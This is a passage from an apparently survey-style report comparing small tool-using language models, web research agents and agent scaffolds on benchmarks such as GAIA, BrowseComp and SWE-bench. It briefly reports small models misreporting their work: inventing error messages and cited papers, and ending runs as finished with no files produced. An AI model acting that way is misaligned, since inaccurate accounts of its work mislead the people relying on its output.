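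Tools help less with conceptual problems. Kang and colleagues' 3B student did worse with tools than without them on precalculus, where the hard part is often knowing how a function behaves. In two of its wrong answers, the code worked correctly but the model made a mistake in its reasoning before or after running it. Asked for the angle between −π/2 and π/2 whose sine is −½, it ran the right function and got −0.5236. The exact answer was −π/6, but it wrote 5π/6. In the other problem, the code correctly found the smallest value of an expression, but the model had misjudged which inputs were possible and concluded that there was no largest value.

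Science tests show a similar pattern. After Cheng and colleagues' training, the 4B model gained 14.5 points on FrontierScience, which involves scientific computation, but only 4.4 on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge. (These figures combine the effects of training and tools.)

Code also helps more on competition problems with a single numerical answer than in mathematics generally. A program that lists every case can replace the insight the problem was meant to test, and the checker marks only the final number. Cheng and colleagues left out problems that ask for a proof, because computers can't easily mark them. Their results are therefore strong evidence about tasks where a program can do the searching and the answer can be checked, and weaker evidence about tasks where neither is possible.

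### How much comes from the teacher

In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the students learned to use tools almost entirely from the teacher. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not directly improve a student's core reasoning. The students don't seem to have lacked programming knowledge, since replacing the 1.5B student with a version specialised in code made almost no difference. The students learned something more like a routine from the teacher's trajectories, including when to search, what to run in Python and how to react to an error.

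A student that learns only by imitation gets no practice with its own mistakes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that recorded trajectories cover only the situations the teacher encountered, while a student in use faces situations created by its own decisions. Kang and colleagues' smaller students, for instance, tended to stay with the first document they found even when it lacked the answer. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) shows a 1.7-billion-parameter student of GPT-4.1 getting stuck in a different way, sending one similar query after another while its teacher made steady progress on the same task. Van Duijn and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to let the student act and have the teacher score its actions. This requires the large model for longer, because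 it must be available throughout training.

Reinforcement learning depends less on the teacher. In Cheng and colleagues' trials of supervised training data, the best version scored 53.3% on BeyondAIME with Python, only three points more than the untrained model. The finished model scored 71.3%. If it started reinforcement learning from about the same level as the best trial version, most of its gain came from reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning failed when it started from a poor imitation of the teacher, so this recipe still needed training on the teacher's trajectories first. *CacheRL* (2026) also begins by training small models on a frontier model's explanations of why it chose each tool. Rainone and colleagues cite a similar conclusion from DeepSeek, which found it better to train a large model by reinforcement learning and distil it into a small one than to train the small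 one directly.

Training can make a small model better than a much larger one at a narrow skill. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, used reinforcement learning to teach an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to pick the right tools from a collection of thousands. On ToolBench, a test of this skill, it beat Llama 4 Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters. The training also carried over to new collections of tools in other fields. Choosing tools is only one part of an agent's work, and the result doesn't show that the 8B model would do the other parts equally well.

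Rainone and colleagues' editor is the clearest case of a small model learning to use a tool without a teacher. It worked because a script could generate the right edits by damaging good code and reversing the damage. Few tasks can be reversed this way, so for most others developers still use a large model to produce the first demonstrations. They need the large model only during training. Cheng and colleagues' 4B model, for example, learned from gpt-oss-120b, but it calls Python and not its teacher when it answers a question.

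## Benchmark reports on small web research agents

Kang and colleagues' student models searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia and could take at most five steps per question. In 2026, several teams trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to search the live web for dozens or hundreds of steps. Developers call these systems deep research agents and compare them with much larger models on public benchmarks.

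### Three benchmarks and one long search

GAIA consists of multi-step questions for a general assistant. Its validation set has 165 questions, and developers of text-only agents use the 103 that need no images or audio. In BrowseComp, the agent must find something, often a person, that fits several obscure clues from different web pages. xBench-DeepSearch is a set of search questions in Chinese. Its first release came out in May 2025 with 100 questions, and a newer one followed in October 2025. In all three benchmarks, the agent must give a short answer that another language model can mark.

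LiteResearcher-4B, which Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *LiteResearcher*, took 140 steps to correctly answer one BrowseComp question. The question asks for an author who has taught at a university, has worked as an editor and has three children, two of them adopted. The author also has books in more than 20 languages, had parents who belonged to the National Rifle Association, and had a recurring nightmare about a wolf creature.

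The agent has two tools. A search returns page addresses with short extracts, and a browse call opens one page and summarizes the information the agent is looking for. The thoughts the agent writes before each call stay in the context window and serve as its notes.

In its first step, the agent noted that the nightmare was the rarest clue and a good place to start, but it then searched for combinations of the more common clues and spent about a hundred steps ruling out more than 20 people. It dismissed Stephen King because his father sold vacuum cleaners, although that doesn't rule out his father being an NRA member. At step 113 it searched for the nightmare and found an interview in which the author Melissa Marr describes one about a wolf with long, witch-like fingernails. It used the remaining steps to check the other clues. A second interview confirmed that Marr's father was an NRA member,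 but nothing in the published record mentions her mother, so the agent accepted that clue on partial evidence.

### Scores of five small agents

LiteResearcher has several close rivals. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model from the recruitment company Boss Zhipin that can also search. *AgentCPM-Explore* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) and Alibaba's *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describe specialised agents. RE-TRAC compresses the record of its own search as it goes, and its scores come from the comparison in *Marco DeepResearch*.

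In the table, "imitation" means training on larger models' trajectories. All scores are percentages, and GAIA scores are for the text-only questions.

| System | Size | Training for search | GAIA | BrowseComp | xBench, May 2025 | xBench, Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.1-3B | 3B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning, mostly on other skills | 69.9 | 19.1 | 75.0 | 39.0 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 4B | Imitation, merging with the original weights, reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 24.1 | 70.0 | 34.0 |
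| LiteResearcher | 4B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning on an offline copy of the web | 71.3 | 27.5 | 78.0 | not given |
| RE-TRAC | 4B | Not given in the comparison | 70.4 | 30.0 | 74.0 | not given |
| Marco DeepResearch | 8B | Imitation of searches that include checks, then reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 31.4 | 82.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with tools | 4B | None | 28.3 | 1.6 | 34.0 | 5.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30B | Specialised search agent | 70.9 | 43.4 | 75.0 | 55.0 |
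| Best general large model in these reports | – | – | 87.4 (Seed-1.8) | 74.9 (Kimi-K2.5) | 78.0 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 75.0 (GPT-5) |

The large models in the last row date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer models had overtaken them by late 2026. Claims in these reports that a small agent matches a large model refer to that earlier generation.

Four of the five small agents score about 70% on GAIA. Nanbeige and Marco each answered 72 of the 103 questions correctly. With so few questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the differences between the four scores mean little.

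Search training improves scores by far more than chance could explain. Yang and colleagues gave the same tools to six Qwen3 models that had no search training, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to one with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. These models scored between 19.5% and 34.0% on GAIA and no higher than 6% on BrowseComp. The previous 3-billion-parameter Nanbeige model scored 19.4% on GAIA before training on synthetic search questions and trajectories, and 58.3% afterwards.

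### Training LiteResearcher on a copy of the web

Qu and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the model that Cheng and colleagues had trained to use Python. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which requires many searches. The agent made 73.2 million tool calls during training, which would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 at commercial rates.

The live web also makes rewards unreliable, because a good search can fail when a page doesn't load. Chen and colleagues therefore discarded failed attempts that involved timeouts or server errors when they trained AgentCPM-Explore. Reinforcement learning on the live web raised its GAIA score only from 60.1% to 63.9%.

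Qu and colleagues built an offline copy of part of the web and a set of questions about it. A language model wrote factual questions with short answers based on pages from Wikipedia and BBC News. One question was what material a craftsman used for a replica of the Apollo Belvedere statue's missing left hand. A filter removed questions that were ambiguous, too easy or had answers that would change over time.

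They then deleted the page that each question came from, so the agent would have to find the fact elsewhere. To make sure other pages contained the fact, they used each question as a web search query and downloaded the results. Two rounds added about 22 million pages to an initial 10 million and cost about $220 in search fees. A local search engine covered the whole collection and answered a query in about 0.15 seconds, ten times as fast as a commercial service.

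A separate process produced harder questions. Software collected linked facts from web pages. A language model then picked one person or thing from those facts as the answer and wrote a question that described the others only vaguely, so the agent would have to work out what each description referred to.

The model first learned to imitate 68,231 successful trajectories from Tongyi DeepResearch, the 30-billion-parameter agent in the table. This raised its GAIA score from 28.2% to 55.6%. Many of the remaining failures were loops, in which the model repeated the same search or reopened the same page until it ran out of tokens.

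Qu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning much as Cheng and colleagues did for maths, with eight attempts per question. They kept only the questions that the current model answered correctly one to seven times out of eight. With the first 10,398 questions, the GAIA score levelled off at 64.7%. They then chose 16,199 questions to suit the improved model and allowed longer searches, and the score rose to 68.3%. The finished agent scored 71.3%.

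Most of the loops disappeared even though training did not penalize length. The share of training attempts that hit the length limit fell from 28% to 2%, and the average attempt shrank from about 18,000 tokens to 12,000. A loop never reaches an answer, so rewarding only correct answers was enough to discourage looping.

The student matched its teacher on GAIA and scored slightly higher on the May 2025 xBench questions. On BrowseComp, where searches are longer, the student scored 27.5%, compared with 43.4% for the teacher.

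LiteResearcher has no code interpreter, which matters in some of its searches. One xBench question asks how many days passed between China's first Olympic rowing gold, on 17 August 2008, and the release of a film on 29 September 2016. The agent found both dates in seven steps. With a code interpreter, it could then have calculated the difference in one line of Python. Instead, it visited several online date calculators, got 2,983 from one of them, and rejected that figure after working out the answer by hand. Its own answer, 2,965, was right, but its working included the incorrect sum 14 + 30 + 29 = 43. The days left over after eight full years are 14 + 29.

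### When a search outgrows the context window

Qu and colleagues estimate that a web page contains about 10,000 tokens, so 13 full pages would fill a context window of 128K tokens. Summarising each page leaves room for more, but a BrowseComp question often requires reading more than 20 pages, and LiteResearcher frequently ran out of room in its window. With a 128K window, it answered 20.3% of a random sample of 400 BrowseComp questions.

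Qu and colleagues then limited the window to 64K tokens and added a memory mechanism. When the window fills, the scaffold calls a summarising model to compress each earlier tool step into one sentence. The agent then continues searching with these sentences instead of the full results. Its score rose to 27.5%, about 29 more correct answers out of 400, and on the Chinese version of BrowseComp it rose from 28.4% to 32.5%. The agent did better with half the window because old search results took up less of it.

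Summaries keep conclusions but lose most of the evidence for them. If the visit to Stephen King's page had been summarized as "King ruled out, father not in the NRA", no later step could have detected that the page didn't show this.

Qu and colleagues don't name the model that writes the summaries. It could be the 4B agent itself, in which case a small model is handling the whole search. If it is a larger model, some of the seven-point gain comes from that model, because its summaries determine what information the agent keeps.

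Chen and colleagues measured how much a similar helper can affect an agent's score, although theirs summarised web pages rather than the agent's history. They kept an early version of their 4B agent fixed and changed only the model that summarised each page. The agent scored 60.1% on GAIA with Qwen3-14B and 62.1% with GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to give the summariser clearer instructions, and the finished agent reached 63.9% with Qwen3-14B. The score for "AgentCPM-Explore-4B" therefore comes from a system with about 18 billion parameters, most of them in the summariser.

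The summariser in those runs never saw the original question. When Chen and colleagues showed it the question, scores ranged from 59% to 69% depending on the summariser, partly because a strong summariser sometimes solved the whole task and passed the answer back to the agent. The "4B" label on the agent's model file does not reflect the summariser's contribution.

Marco DeepResearch deals with a full context window more drastically. When a search reaches its step limit or otherwise breaks down, the scaffold deletes everything except the instructions and the question, and the agent starts again. Zhu and colleagues report that these restarts raised the agent's score on 200 sampled BrowseComp questions from 17.3% to 23.7%.

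The same 8B model then checked each proposed answer, kept searching within a limit of 600 tool calls, and chose among all its candidates at the end. This raised the score to 32.3%. Checking helps because it is much easier than finding an answer. Once the model proposes Melissa Marr, for example, it can test her against the six clues with a few searches. Together, restarts and checking added 15 points by using more computation per question, without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning had added only 0.8 points on the same questions.

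### How far to trust developers' scores

Developers rarely run the rival systems themselves. Chen and colleagues, for example, take most of their large-model scores from an earlier report on the MiroThinker agent. Published scores for the same model can also differ. The LiteResearcher, AgentCPM-Explore and Nanbeige reports all list a GAIA score of 63.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but Zhu and colleagues list 75.1%. Whether LiteResearcher, at 71.3%, outperforms DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore depends on which score is used.

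The choice of comparison model can be just as misleading. Qu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both compare their agents with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores only 19.6% on BrowseComp. Zhu and colleagues report 67.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, another model from the same company. The small agents' BrowseComp scores aren't directly comparable with each other either, because developers used different samples, context windows and limits on tool calls.

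Qu and colleagues also tracked GAIA scores during training and used them to compare training methods. This could favour methods that happened to suit those 103 GAIA questions, even if none of the questions entered the training data.

Agents with web access could also find a benchmark's answers online. Yang and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, a site where researchers publish models and datasets, including benchmarks. Qu and colleagues checked by hand that four of their published trajectories contained no leaked answers, but this is weak evidence about the hundreds of other searches behind their scores.

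Chen and colleagues make the boldest claim about small models. Their 4B model solved 97.09% of the GAIA questions, or 100 out of 103, and they conclude that small models lack stability and not ability. But a question counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. A model that gets a question right one time in 20 would pass that test 96% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. A user without the answer key would still have to pick out the right attempt, and the single-attempt score is 63.9%. (The abstract credits the finished agent with the 97.09%, while the main text credits a version from before reinforcement learning.)

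The closest thing to an outside test in these reports is a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, who developed a competing agent, Marco. They ran AgentCPM-Explore and the 8-billion-parameter version of MiroThinker on the October 2025 xBench questions, and each scored 34%. Marco scored 42%, but its developers knew how to get the best results from their own agent and may not have known how to do so with the other two.

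A correct short answer is also weak evidence of good research. One GAIA question asks how many of the articles *Nature* published in 2020 would be wrong to claim statistical significance if their average p-value were 0.04. LiteResearcher found two article counts, 1,002 and 1,037, chose the first, multiplied it by 0.04 and rounded up to 41, the expected answer. The other count would have given 42. LiteResearcher read the two pages carefully, but the question wrongly assumes that a p-value of 0.04 means a claim has a 4% chance of being wrong. A good researcher would have objected to the question, and the benchmark would have marked the objection as a failure.

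### Where the gap widens

Small agents come closest to large models on GAIA and the older xBench questions. Comparing models of different sizes in the same scaffold helps show how the gap changes with longer searches. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) does this with three Qwen3 models that had no special training for search. Its scaffold splits a question into smaller tasks, gives each its own context window, and passes on short summaries of the results. The paper uses BrowseComp-Plus, which has BrowseComp's questions but a fixed collection of pages, so the pages couldn't change between runs.

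| Test | Average tool calls (32B model) | 8B | 32B | 235B | Gap between 8B and 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xBench, May 2025 | 33 | 60.0% | 65.0% | 72.0% | 12.0 points |
| GAIA | 37 | 46.6% | 55.3% | 63.1% | 16.5 points |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 68 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 61.3% | 21.3 points |

The gap grows with the number of tool calls, but this trend is based on only three tests, and longer searches also tend to be harder in other ways. Within BrowseComp-Plus, the 8B model scored 84% on easy questions and the 235B model scored 94%. On medium questions they scored 30% and 68%. On hard questions they scored 6% and 22%, a narrower gap than on medium ones because even the large model usually failed.

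Reinforcement learning on 680 other BrowseComp-Plus questions raised the 8B model's average to 49.6%, slightly above the untrained 32B model but still well below the untrained 235B one.

MiroThinker's scores fit the pattern less well. According to Zhu and colleagues' table, its first version scored 31.1% on BrowseComp with 8 billion parameters and 47.1% with 72 billion. On GAIA it scored 66.4% and 81.9%, almost the same gap in percentage points. The relative gap is still wider on BrowseComp, where the larger model answered about 51% more questions correctly than the smaller one, compared with about 23% more on GAIA.

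The newer xBench questions separate the models more sharply. Between the May and October sets, Marco's score fell from 82% to 42% and Nanbeige's from 75% to 39%, while GPT-5's fell only from 77.8% to 75.0%. Leaked answers to the older questions could explain part of the small agents' drop, but the new questions also seem to be much harder. Even Qwen3-8B, which had no search training to tune it to the old set, fell from 31% to 2%. MiniMax-M2.1, a large model, also dropped much more than GPT-5, from 68.7% to 43.0%, about level with Marco.

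The widest gap in Zhu and colleagues' comparison is on DeepSearchQA, where the agent must find every item that meets a description and judge when its list is complete. Marco scored 29.2% and MiroThinker's 8B version 36.7%, while GPT-5 scored 79.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.0%. In the search for Melissa Marr, the agent could use the six clues to decide when to stop, but requests for complete lists and most open-ended research questions provide no such check.

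## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Restarts and checking added 15 points to Marco DeepResearch's score without any change to its weights, but this is one developer's report about one agent. Other researchers have tested the effect more directly by running the same models in several scaffolds.

### Why checking and retrying could help

Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then finishes the task 0.95^50 = 7.7% of the time. If the scaffold checks every step and gives the model one more try whenever it finds a mistake, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The same model, still 95% accurate on each try, then finishes the task 0.9975^50 = 88% of the time.

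*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of feedback to distinguish a scaffold from a well-prepared prompt, which can't detect that a step went wrong.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, a model that gets a step wrong will often get it wrong again. If the second try works only half the time, the task succeeds 28% of the time, and if it never works, the success rate falls back to 8%. The calculation also assumes a perfect checker. A checker that misses a fifth of the mistakes lowers the 88% to 55%. Some steps, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be retried at all.

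### A scaffold built for small models

In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a scaffold for models of 1 to 9 billion parameters running on a home computer. When the model signals that it has finished, Mingbird checks the working folder, runs the task's own tests if there are any, and rejects the signal if work is missing. If the model calls the same tool eight times in a row, and four of those calls are identical, Mingbird disables that tool for the rest of the task.

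One experiment compared the Mingbird scaffold with three existing scaffolds on 18 tasks and four models, in 288 runs. Two of the models have about 2 and 4 billion parameters, and two larger ones, with 12 and 35 billion, served as controls. Each task requires particular files, such as a literature review or a cleaned dataset, and a program scores whatever is in the folder at the end. Averaged over the four models, Mingbird scored 88.6 out of 100, and the other scaffolds scored 63.1, 47.9 and 40.5.

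Mingbird's lead was much larger on the smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B, which the paper counts as a 2B model. It scored 82.1 with Mingbird and 27.1 with the best of the other scaffolds. Based on the overall averages, Mingbird led goose, the next-best scaffold overall, by at most 16 points on average across the three larger models.

With the other scaffolds, the 2B model stopped within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes, and 31 of the 54 runs scored zero. Mingbird rejected at least one claim of completion in 40 of its 72 runs, and 20 of those 40 then produced every required file. On 18 new tasks, switching off five of Mingbird's six completion measures lowered the score by 15.2 points (95% interval 6.4 to 24.6). Putting the same instruction in the task text did not eliminate the difference.

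A scaffold can also make a model perform worse. To save context, Mingbird gives small models only the last 2,500 characters of a command's output. In one test, Wang and Huang placed three error messages about 4,600 characters from the end, so the 2B model didn't receive them. It wrote three plausible messages that were not in the log. It scored 35 on that test, compared with 100 when it was given more of the output.

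### Five scaffolds at four sizes

In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) then compared a later version of Mingbird with four other scaffolds. One of them, pi, is a minimal kit with four tools. OpenCode and goose are full products designed around strong models, and mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line. They ran three sizes of Qwen3.5 (0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters) and IBM's Granite 4.2 (3.7 billion) on a Windows computer with an 8 GB graphics card.

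There were 18 tasks, including checking a manuscript's claims against its own tables, turning raw sensor data into a clean file and a list of rejected rows, and writing a rollout plan. All scaffolds had the same time limit for a given task and model. It was usually 1.3 times the longest completed run from an earlier round, and always between 10 minutes and two hours. The context window was 32,768 tokens, and the models' reasoning mode was off. The score for a task is

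score = 4/7 × share of milestone checks passed + 3/7 × share of final-file checks passed

The table gives average scores out of 100, with a run that reached the time limit counting as zero.

| Scaffold | 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B (Granite) | 4.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 66.4 | 59.3 | 76.2 | 96.8 |
| pi | 17.2 | 40.9 | 71.4 | 89.3 |
| goose | 18.6 | 37.2 | 26.2 | 71.8 |
| OpenCode | 11.2 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 63.2 |
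| mini-swe-agent | 1.2 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 15.0 |

Mingbird has the highest average at every size, but of the four preregistered comparisons with goose, one at each size, only those at 0.75B and 4.7B remain significant after correction for multiple tests. At 3.7B, Mingbird and pi are tied. Many of pi's runs at that size were slow but productive, and when the checker scores the files that existed at the time limit, pi leads slightly, 86.9 to 84.1.

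Scores for the smallest model are also unstable. In three rounds with identical settings, the 0.75B model with Mingbird averaged 66.4, 50.3 and 43.1. Only the highest of these beats the 63.2 that a model six times its size scored in OpenCode, so the table is weak evidence that a scaffold can make up for a sixfold difference in size. Mingbird's lead over goose at 0.75B was steadier, at 50.8 points in the first round and 47.6 in the second, though the second figure falls to 31.5 if runs that the server cut short are included.

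The bigger reservation is that Wang and Huang wrote Mingbird, the tasks and the scoring program. Mingbird also came first or tied for first on τ²-bench, an outside test with a simulated user, but against a limited set of rivals. The scoring is also shallow. Of the 117 checks, 44 test only whether a file exists. In one task, the 0.75B model got full marks with both Mingbird and pi, although with Mingbird it invented 22 of the 28 papers it cited by identifier, and with pi it cited only the 18 real ones.

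Two people scored 60 sets of files without knowing which scaffold had produced them. They agreed that the content was wrong in 8 of the 34 sets with perfect scores from the checker. Their ranking of the scaffolds matched the checker's, except that goose and Mingbird swapped the top two places. Those differences were within the margin of error, and the sample included only runs that had produced files. The table therefore mainly shows how often each system delivered what the task specified, and is weaker evidence of the quality of the work.

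### The same failing command, 273 times

Across all sizes, 127 of the 357 usable runs produced none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 ended normally, as if the work were done. Mingbird had 4 of these empty runs out of 70, pi had 15 of 72, goose 26 of 71, OpenCode 32 of 72 and mini-swe-agent 50 of 72. Mini-swe-agent requires a command in a fixed format in every reply, and it ended most runs with the Qwen models because they kept breaking the format.

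One run in pi shows how a small model can use up its context window without making progress. The 0.75B model had to list the contents of a folder whose path contained a space. It left out the quotation marks, and the command line returned the error "cd: too many arguments". The model then issued 274 listing commands, 273 of them identical. Each failure added 113 tokens to the context, and the run stopped with nothing written when the context reached 32,767 tokens.

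Retrying doesn't help here because the errors are far from independent. When the same model started repeating a call on the same task in Mingbird, Mingbird disabled that call. After ten more attempts, Mingbird cut the context from 7,033 tokens to 2,237. The model then wrote the files and scored 78.6.

Wang and Huang switched off the Mingbird rule that blocks long streaks of the same call. The 0.75B model's average score fell by 41.1 points. On eight of the 18 tasks, it produced files only with the rule on, and no task showed the reverse. Each task ran once per setting, and individual task scores at this model size vary by almost that many points between repeats, so the eight tasks are better evidence than the exact size of the drop.

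The completion checks mattered less than their designers had expected. Switching off all six lowered scores by 8.0 points at 0.75B and 11.7 at 1.9B, and made no difference at the two larger sizes. Chance could explain each of these results. The margins of error are wide, so the results don't clearly contradict the 15.2 points in the earlier study. But they suggest that the 50-step calculation describes the wrong problem for the smallest models, because a scaffold has to keep these models working on a task before it can correct their finished work.

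Some of Mingbird's advantage is specific to Windows, since it is the only one of the five scaffolds that tells the model which operating system it is on. Mingbird's lead over OpenCode at 0.75B falls only from 54.6 to 49.4 points when every task where OpenCode ran into the unquoted path is left out. Doing the same for pi leaves seven tasks, too few to tell whether Mingbird is still ahead.

### Do weaker models gain more?

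If scaffolds make up for what a model lacks, weak models should gain the most from them. Public leaderboard scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing reported bugs in real software, seem to fit this prediction. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these scores to compare richer scaffolds with the simpler mini-swe-agent. SWE-agent added 9.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.1 for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, while OpenHands added 13.6 and 5.5 points respectively.

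Stronger models also have less room to improve. A third scaffold, listed as "Tools", added 10.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 5.6 for Claude 4 Opus. These gains equal 22%, 21% and 17% of the bugs each model had failed to fix with mini-swe-agent, which is much closer to constant. SWE-agent's contribution still shrinks by this measure, from 20% to 12%.

Hu and colleagues then ran their own tests with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, none of them small. On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-swe-agent narrowed from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, however, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest.

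On harder, more open-ended work, the trend reversed. In ProgramBench, the model has to write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. Only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. There was a similar threshold on GitTaskBench, where the model has to work out how to use an existing code repository for a new task.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting any data that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. He ran five models on 139 of GAIA's general-assistant questions, three times each, in three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, is a plain cycle of thought, action and observation. The second splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third has the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools.

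The table gives the difference between each Claude model's best and worst scaffold. It leaves out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's software interface.

| Model, weakest first | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction holds on the easier questions but fails on the harder ones, where Opus scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Some of that 28-point gap comes from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organises the work, because ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor. On the harder questions, the gap was smaller for other companies' leading models, at 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

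### Task length can reverse the order

The calculation with checks and retries shows how both sides could be right. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed, first without checks and then with a perfect check and one retry per step.

| Success per step | 10 steps | Gain | 50 steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% → 17.5% | 16.9 points | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| 80% | 10.7% → 66.5% | 55.7 points | 0.0% → 13.0% | 13.0 points |
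| 95% | 59.9% → 97.5% | 37.7 points | 7.7% → 88.2% | 80.5 points |
| 99% | 90.4% → 99.9% | 9.5 points | 60.5% → 99.5% | 39.0 points |

The model with 80% reliability gains more than the one with 95% on the short task, but less on the long task, because it still makes too many mistakes to finish. A scaffold helps most when a model is close to being able to do the task. The strongest models can already do familiar bug fixes and answer easy GAIA questions, but they are the only ones close to being able to write whole programs.

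This can't be the whole explanation, since Haiku gained almost as much as Opus on the harder GAIA questions. Scaffolds also differ in how much skill they require from the model. Haiku scored 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to write a full plan first, well below its score with either of the other scaffolds. A planning scaffold only works if the model can write a usable plan. A rule that blocks repeated calls requires no skill from the model, which may be why it helped the 0.75-billion-parameter model so much.

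Software can also take over work the model would otherwise do. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this for web research with a scaffold that searches passages of up to 1,024 tokens, ranks them, and shows the agent only the most relevant snippet from each, roughly a tenth of the passage. The agent can ask for more of a passage, and snippets it has already seen don't appear again in full. With the model fixed, this scaffold was more accurate than two established ones for all three models tested, GPT-5.4 and two open models, on each of three benchmarks. The smallest model had 27 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show how much a small model would gain.

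Even Wang and Huang's results don't show clearly which model sizes gain most from a better scaffold. On the tasks that all scaffolds completed without server faults, Mingbird's lead over the best rival shrinks from 46 points at 0.75B to 7 at 4.7B, but the gap between the best and worst scaffold grows from 65 points to 78. The lead shrinks mainly because pi improves rapidly with model size and Mingbird is close to the maximum score at 4.7B. The gap between best and worst stays wide because mini-swe-agent fails with every Qwen model.

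### How much of the variation each explains

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) varied the model and the scaffold independently in a set of simulated laboratories called Corral. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific fields, from setting up a molecular simulation to identifying an unknown compound. They also measured each model's knowledge and reasoning in each field with separate test questions. They then used those measurements, the task and the scaffold in a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed.

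Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the field and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The researchers conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the failures they found. In 68% of the runs they analysed, for example, the agent ignored evidence it had just collected.

But they tested only two scaffolds, ReAct and one that used structured tool calls, and both run the same basic loop. By contrast, scaffold choice accounts for 54% of the variation among the 20 average scores in Wang and Huang's table and model choice for 30%, with the rest coming from particular combinations. Without mini-swe-agent, the shares are 41% for scaffold and 45% for model. These figures depend on which models and scaffolds were compared, so the 1.5% can't be applied to small models in scaffolds that differ widely.

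In another Corral experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. For routine work, such as training a model to predict chemical properties, one or two steps raised the success rate. For identifying a molecule from its spectra or planning a synthesis, agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution. Help with procedure was enough when the task had a well-defined path, but the other tasks required reasoning that the agents lacked and a scaffold can't supply.

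On those harder tasks, molecule identification and chemical analysis, an agent also had less than a 5% chance of succeeding on every one of four to six attempts.

### Is there a size below which scaffolding stops helping?

No such size appeared in these comparisons, which went down to 0.75 billion parameters. Mingbird's lead over the next-best scaffold was largest at 0.75 billion. Rainone and colleagues' editing tool likewise helped their 1-billion-parameter model more than their larger ones, though they had trained that model to use it.

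At 0.75B, two of the 18 tasks scored zero in all five scaffolds. These were the sensor-data task and a long task designed to strain the context window. At 1.9B, at least one scaffold scored higher than another on every task, so no task scored zero in every scaffold.

The limit depends on compression as well as parameter count. Wang and Huang also ran the 3.7B Granite model at four levels of compression, which left its parameter count unchanged. With Mingbird, it scored 86.0 at 6.50 bits per weight, 82.2 at 4.85 bits, 45.8 at 3.63 bits and 2.9 at 3.15 bits. Mingbird's checks and loop-breaking rules couldn't prevent the drop, and the score in pi fell to zero at 3.15 bits.

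An unsuitable scaffold can itself limit a model's performance. The 4.7B model scored 96.8 in Mingbird and 15.0 in mini-swe-agent, and the reply format caused most of the difference. Wang and Huang also cite a study of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters in which a minimal scaffold sometimes did worse than a plain prompt.

At the upper end of the size range, a model with 35.5 billion total and about 3 billion active parameters averaged around 95 over the 18 tasks with either goose or Mingbird, and the two averages were within a point of each other. The tasks had become too easy for this model to show a difference between the scaffolds. Much larger models still gained 7 to 9 points from moving to OpenCode when writing whole programs from scratch, but none of these studies tested a small model on that task.

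## Small models in software vulnerability discovery

The scaffold experiments mostly used tasks that researchers wrote for the purpose. Searching for security flaws tests models on software that people rely on, and its maintainers can confirm whether a reported flaw is real.

### What Mythos found

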